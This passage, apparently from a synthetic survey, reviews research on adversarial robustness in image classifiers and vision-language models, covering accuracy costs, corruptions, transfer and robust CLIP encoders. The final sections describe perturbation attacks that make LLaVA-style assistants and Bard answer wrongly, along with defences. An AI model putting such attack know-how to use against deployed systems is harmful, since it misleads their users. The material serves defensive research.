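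The networks' accuracies under that attack also covered a limited range, from 42.3% to 64.4%, and none was an ordinary network. The study therefore cannot show whether adversarial training moves a network's boundaries closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020) which suggests that it does. When shown MNIST and CIFAR-10 images designed to make an ordinary network and a robust one disagree, people tended to agree with the robust one.

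### The set of images a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compare networks with people over all possible images. For a class such as "cat", they consider every image to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. They sample these images by starting from random noise, following the gradient that raises the probability, and stopping as soon as it passes 0.9.

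They estimate the region's dimension in two ways. The first is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The second method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In *d* dimensions, the median ratio is 2^(1/*d*), or 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. With a limited number of samples, this method underestimates high dimensions.

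For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the second method gave at least 500. For photographs of one class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20. Samples from the network's regions look like noise to people. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently assigns vastly more images to a class than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment.

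They argue that this explains adversarial perturbations, because a region that fills most of image space must pass close to every picture. To make the idea precise, they model the region as a filled ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D* dimensions, with its centre at a random point. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

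where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In each of the *D* − *d* directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the point cannot get any closer, so all of this difference remains. In the other *d* directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts. In their simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

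The argument also has a weakness, because the distance in the formula depends on size as well as dimension. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 470. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, four times the longest change allowed by 8/255. The model makes it plausible that large regions lie close to most points, but it does not explain distances as short as those in actual attacks.

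Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from the leaderboard, the dimension of the class regions fell as robust accuracy rose, and their distance from random noise grew. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. Their samples were sometimes recognisable, but only for the classes with the lowest dimensions. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from regions with participation ratios between 80 and 140. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced only noise, so it was fairly stable around photographs but still classified meaningless images with high confidence for every class.

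The correlation does not establish the direction of cause. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires low-dimensional class regions, but adversarial training could produce both. The sampling method may also create part of the relationship. The search starts from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions and stops at the threshold. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to reach the threshold, so the samples are still almost the original noise and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires a longer search, during which the samples can become more alike. The measured dimension could therefore be a result of the class region's distance from the starting noise rather than its cause. A more direct test would train networks to have smaller class regions, without using attacks, and then measure their robustness.

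The comparison with people is also uneven, because people would confidently call drawings and noisy pictures a dog, as well as photographs. The region of images that people would call a dog probably has a higher dimension than 10 or 20, though the noise-like samples show that it differs greatly from the network's region.

### Straight paths and matched activations

Robust classifiers also resemble human vision in how they represent video. Each frame is a point in the space of pixel values, and a video traces a path through that space, usually a very crooked one. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) build on a finding by Hénaff and colleagues (2019) that the corresponding path in human perception is straighter. To measure straightness in a network, they take its activations for successive frames, compute the change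 from each frame to the next, and average the angles between successive changes. An angle of zero means that the path continues straight.

Every adversarially trained classifier tested had straighter paths than its ordinary counterpart, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. Ordinary classifiers made the paths more crooked than they were in the pixels. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those with straighter paths also had higher accuracy under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Of two ImageNet networks compared, the robust one gave steadier probabilities for the correct class during a video.

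Not all robust networks straighten the paths, however. Networks trained to withstand blur and noise did not, and neither did a network with the visual-cortex front end. In that network, the paths became straighter up to the point where the model adds noise, then much more crooked. Switching off the noise removed only part of the added crookedness. Adversarially trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel separately, also made the paths more crooked than the input, presumably because their output has to follow every movement. Harrington and colleagues conclude that straightness comes from adversarial training of classifiers and not from robustness as such. The measure also ignores which class a network assigns to the frames, so a straight path does not rule out the disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found.

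Researchers can also test which differences between images a network ignores. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the same object in both. The rebuilt training images of Ilyas and colleagues are metamers, and people can recognise the intended class in them only if the network used to make them was robust. But even robust networks ignore some differences that people notice. According to Reznik and colleagues, Feather and colleagues (2023) found that people's ability to recognise a network's metamers closely tracked other networks' ability to recognise them. When both fail, the original network is ignoring differences that matter to people and to other networks. Individual people may have similar quirks of vision, but finding them would require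 optimising images against a single observer, which is difficult in an experiment.

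## Tests outside the trained perturbation: accuracy costs, corruptions and new tasks

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than normally trained ones, as expected if they ignore differences that matter to people. The size of the increase depends on the data, the perturbation budget and the quality of the training.

### The price in clean accuracy

The most direct way to measure how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses is to compare it with ordinary training on the same architecture. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 92.44% after adversarial training with 20 million synthetic images. The loss of 2.3 points would probably be larger without the synthetic images. A slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10, adversarially trained without extra images, has 57.09% robust accuracy and 85.31%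 clean accuracy, more than nine points below the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than 2.3 points even at half the budget. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started from an ordinary InternImage-T, a modern convolutional network, with 83.5% clean accuracy. After 50 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255, it had 72.9% clean accuracy and 47.0% under AutoAttack. The Swin Transformer lost seven points when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained it adversarially for the same budget. Larger L2 budgets reduce accuracy more. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several architectures with an L2 budget of 3, and three of them lost between 15 and 20 points.

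Some of this loss comes from poor training rather than from robustness itself. When Singh and colleagues adversarially trained a ConvNeXt-T, another convolutional network, from random weights, it reached 64.0% clean and 37.1% robust accuracy. Starting from an ordinarily trained network raised these figures to 69.4% and 41.6%, and stronger data augmentation with 300 epochs instead of 50 raised them to 72.4% and 48.6%. Better architectures also tend to improve both clean and robust accuracy. In the *EasyRobust* comparison by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), an adversarially trained Swin-B had 75.05% clean and 47.42% robust accuracy, while an old VGG13 had 49.14% and 23.08%. Better training may not eliminate the loss entirely, though. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that adversarial pretraining can lower clean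 accuracy even with unlimited data, for a simplified transformer and normally distributed data.

### More classes, and mixing two classifiers

CIFAR-100 has the same image size and number of training images as CIFAR-10, but ten times as many classes. In April 2026, the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The same architecture, trained by the same method with the same number of synthetic images, reaches 93.25% and 70.69% on CIFAR-10. Attacks therefore overturn 24% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100.

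Adding classes can shorten a prediction's safe distance under the margin bound but never lengthen it, because a new class may become the closest competitor. Many of the added classes are also similar to one another. Telling a maple from an oak takes finer detail than telling a frog from a ship, and an attacker can change fine detail more easily. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 original training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and robust training needs a lot of data. The leaderboards don't show how much each factor contributes.

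Combining a robust network with an ordinary one recovers much of the lost clean accuracy. The simplest method averages the two networks' class probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the ordinary one. Even if an attacker makes the ordinary network give a wrong class a probability of 1, the mixture is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. On clean images where the robust network is unsure, the ordinary network can decide the result. Mixing works well if the robust network is usually confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong.

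RobustBench lists two refined versions from 2024, *MixedNUTS* and *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. Both combine a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
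| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |

On CIFAR-100, *MixedNUTS* gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gains only two points of clean accuracy, because the robust network makes few errors on clean images. The mixtures also use outside training data and run two networks for every prediction. They improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but don't make either network's features more robust.

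### Other norms and budgets

Singh and colleagues trained networks only against L-infinity changes of 4/255, then attacked them with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. An attack that spreads its budget evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each colour value by only 1.3 levels out of 255 under L2 and about 0.1 under L1, well within the trained limit of 4 levels. An attack that concentrates its budget can move four values across their full range under L2 and 75 under L1.

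A small change to the architecture had a large effect on robustness to these attacks. Networks such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers normally begin by cutting the picture into separate patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a convolutional stem, a few layers of small overlapping filters.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 65.88% | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
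| ConvNeXt-T | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B with stem | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

On ConvNeXt-T, the stem added less than one point of accuracy against the trained attack but about ten points against each of the other two attacks. Singh and colleagues do not know why. The gain was at most 1.5 points on ConvNeXt-B, and the stem slightly lowered ViT-B's accuracy under L1 attacks. The ranking of the two largest networks in the table also depends on the norm, so a leaderboard for one norm does not reliably predict the rankings for others. Training against several norms at once gives broader protection, but according to Singh and colleagues it does worse in each norm than training for that norm alone.

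Accuracy declines steadily as the perturbation budget grows within the same norm. The ConvNeXt-B with a stem had 66.9% accuracy at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Fine-tuning a version of this network for 8/255 raised accuracy at that budget to 33.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%. Testing the network on 256 by 256 pixel images, slightly larger than those it had trained on, raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and accuracy at 4/255 by 1.2 points, even though the attacker had more values to change.

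Shifts, rotations and visible patches lie far outside all these budgets. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black value next to an edge white, a change of 255 levels. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of an ImageNet picture but can change 7,500 values across their full range, an L2 length of 87. No certificate or robust accuracy for a small perturbation covers such changes. Robustness to one kind of change also need not imply robustness to another. Singh and colleagues cite work in which ordinarily trained transformers and ResNets ranked differently under small perturbations than under patches.

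### Blur, noise, fog and contrast

Corruptions such as blur and fog also exceed the usual limits on perturbation size, but nobody chooses them to make the network fail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both improve accuracy under all types of noise and many types of blur, but lower it under fog and reduced contrast.

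The paper explains this pattern by spatial frequency. Noise and blur largely affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones, which carry the broad areas of light and dark. Both training methods make a network less sensitive to high frequencies, so it performs better when these are noisy or missing. But it then relies more on low frequencies, which fog and reduced contrast disturb.

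*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) supports this explanation with an experiment. It describes a penalty that pushes a network's input gradients towards low or high frequencies. Favouring low frequencies improved accuracy under attack and under high-frequency corruptions, but reduced it under low-frequency ones. Favouring high frequencies had the opposite effects. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because the experiment changed the frequency bias itself.

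The explanation does not provide an equally simple remedy for fog. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) cites a finding that adding random low-frequency patterns to the training images, the apparent counterpart of adding noise, fails to improve low-frequency robustness and can even worsen performance on fog. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, so such patterns destroy much of what the network needs to recognise the object.

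Adversarial training is rarely the best choice for corruptions overall. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training with Gaussian noise did better on average on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions added, although adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. On ImageNet, Dapello and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 6.5 points less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary one. Methods designed for corruptions can also avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, a data augmentation method, at 76.91% clean accuracy and a mean corruption error of 57.49 (lower is better). AdvProp, which uses adversarial images to improve ordinary recognition, had nearly the same clean accuracy but an error of 70.81.

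### Robust features as a starting point for new tasks

Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data. Salman and colleagues found that robust networks were good starting points for 12 image classification tasks, even though they have lower clean accuracy and more accurate ImageNet networks usually adapt better. They tested both training only a linear classifier on the last hidden layer of a fixed network and fine-tuning all the weights.

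| New task | Fixed, ordinary | Fixed, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Pet breeds | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed features, the robust network had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, though sometimes by less than 0.2 points. With fine-tuning, the differences were smaller, and the ordinary network was slightly better on two tasks. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects. These figures are for clean images, so the benefit does not depend on the network being attacked.

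Robustness and ImageNet accuracy seem to contribute separately to accuracy on new tasks. One architecture had 73.66% ImageNet accuracy after ordinary training and 56.78% after robust training, yet the robust version did better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning (97.27% against 96.08%). Among networks trained with the same L2 budget of 3, however, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10.

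The best training budget was an L2 norm of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. CIFAR pictures must be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels wide to fit a network made for ImageNet, so each pixel becomes a block of about 49. This makes any difference between two pictures roughly seven times as large in the L2 norm, so a network can ignore fairly large changes and still detect the difference. When the researchers first shrank the pictures of all 12 tasks to 32 by 32 pixels, the effect of the budget was much more similar across tasks. A small budget is therefore safer for tasks that depend on fine detail.

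Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that models made robust on ImageNet did not stay robust after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. To keep the robustness, developers have to use adversarial training on the new task too. Singh and colleagues did this with a ConvNeXt-B trained for perturbations of 8/255, which reached 93.55% clean and 58.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

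This second round of adversarial training can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that single-step attacks are much more stable in adversarial fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Compared with multi-step attacks, they took a quarter of the time and lowered robust accuracy by 0.39 points at a budget of 4/255 and by 1.39 points at 8/255.

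Adversarial fine-tuning is riskier when it starts from an ordinary network. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that such networks often adapt poorly to the new task, even at small perturbation budgets, and sometimes end with accuracy close to chance. Singh and colleagues benefited from starting with ordinary networks, but those networks had already learned the same ImageNet classes. Learning a new task and robustness together is harder, and the 2025 paper proposes varying the budget during training to make it easier.

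### Image encoders in vision-language models

A vision-language model writes answers to questions about images. In LLaVA, a widely used design, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection layer converts these into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder is usually CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web to give matching images and texts similar vectors. An attacker can backpropagate the loss on the correct answer through all three parts to the pixels.

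Most defences, such as FARE, fine-tune CLIP on perturbed images while keeping its vectors close to the originals, so developers can swap the new encoder into an existing model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) instead took AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained from the start on perturbed web images and their captions, and trained LLaVA with it in the usual way. In another version, they also perturbed the images while training the projection layer and language model.

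The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with an attack budget of 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and is not a percentage.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
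| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, further adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L loses less accuracy on ordinary pictures than FARE and gives much more protection. The loss is largest on tasks that depend on fine detail. On questions that require reading words in a picture, clean accuracy was 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE.

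The encoder has to be robust before the adversarial training starts. When Malik and colleagues applied the same training to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the caption score on clean images fell to 54.8 and the scores under attack stayed at zero. Updating the robust encoder during this stage lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

Malik and colleagues conclude that learning from images and text together is the critical factor, because an encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did worse than FARE under attack. But that encoder was also smaller and had seen far less data, so scale, rather than the lack of captions, could explain the difference. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) offers some separate support for their conclusion, since fine-tuning CLIP on perturbed web images with their captions improved robustness, while using the same kind of loss on ImageNet did not.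 With 100,000 image-text pairs, one encoder reached 56.07% clean accuracy over 14 datasets and 33.62% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

Robust encoders can handle visible changes worse than ordinary ones. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP encoders on photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached. Encoders made robust by FARE and a similar method classified 31.6% correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP. They also did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified but difficult photographs, with 34.17% accuracy compared with about 90% for people. Jia and colleagues did not test AdvXLCLIP-L, whose broader training might avoid this problem.

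Jia and colleagues cite a successful attack on Google's Bard, a commercial assistant, that used carefully crafted image perturbations. The attack shows that deployed systems can be vulnerable too, but it does not measure how well any defence works in deployment. Operators who cannot retrain their model can add random noise to each incoming image, which takes little computation. In Malik and colleagues' tests, this raised the performance of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, even when the attacker averaged over noisy copies. They caution that the noise does not protect against attackers who know the whole system and adapt fully to it.
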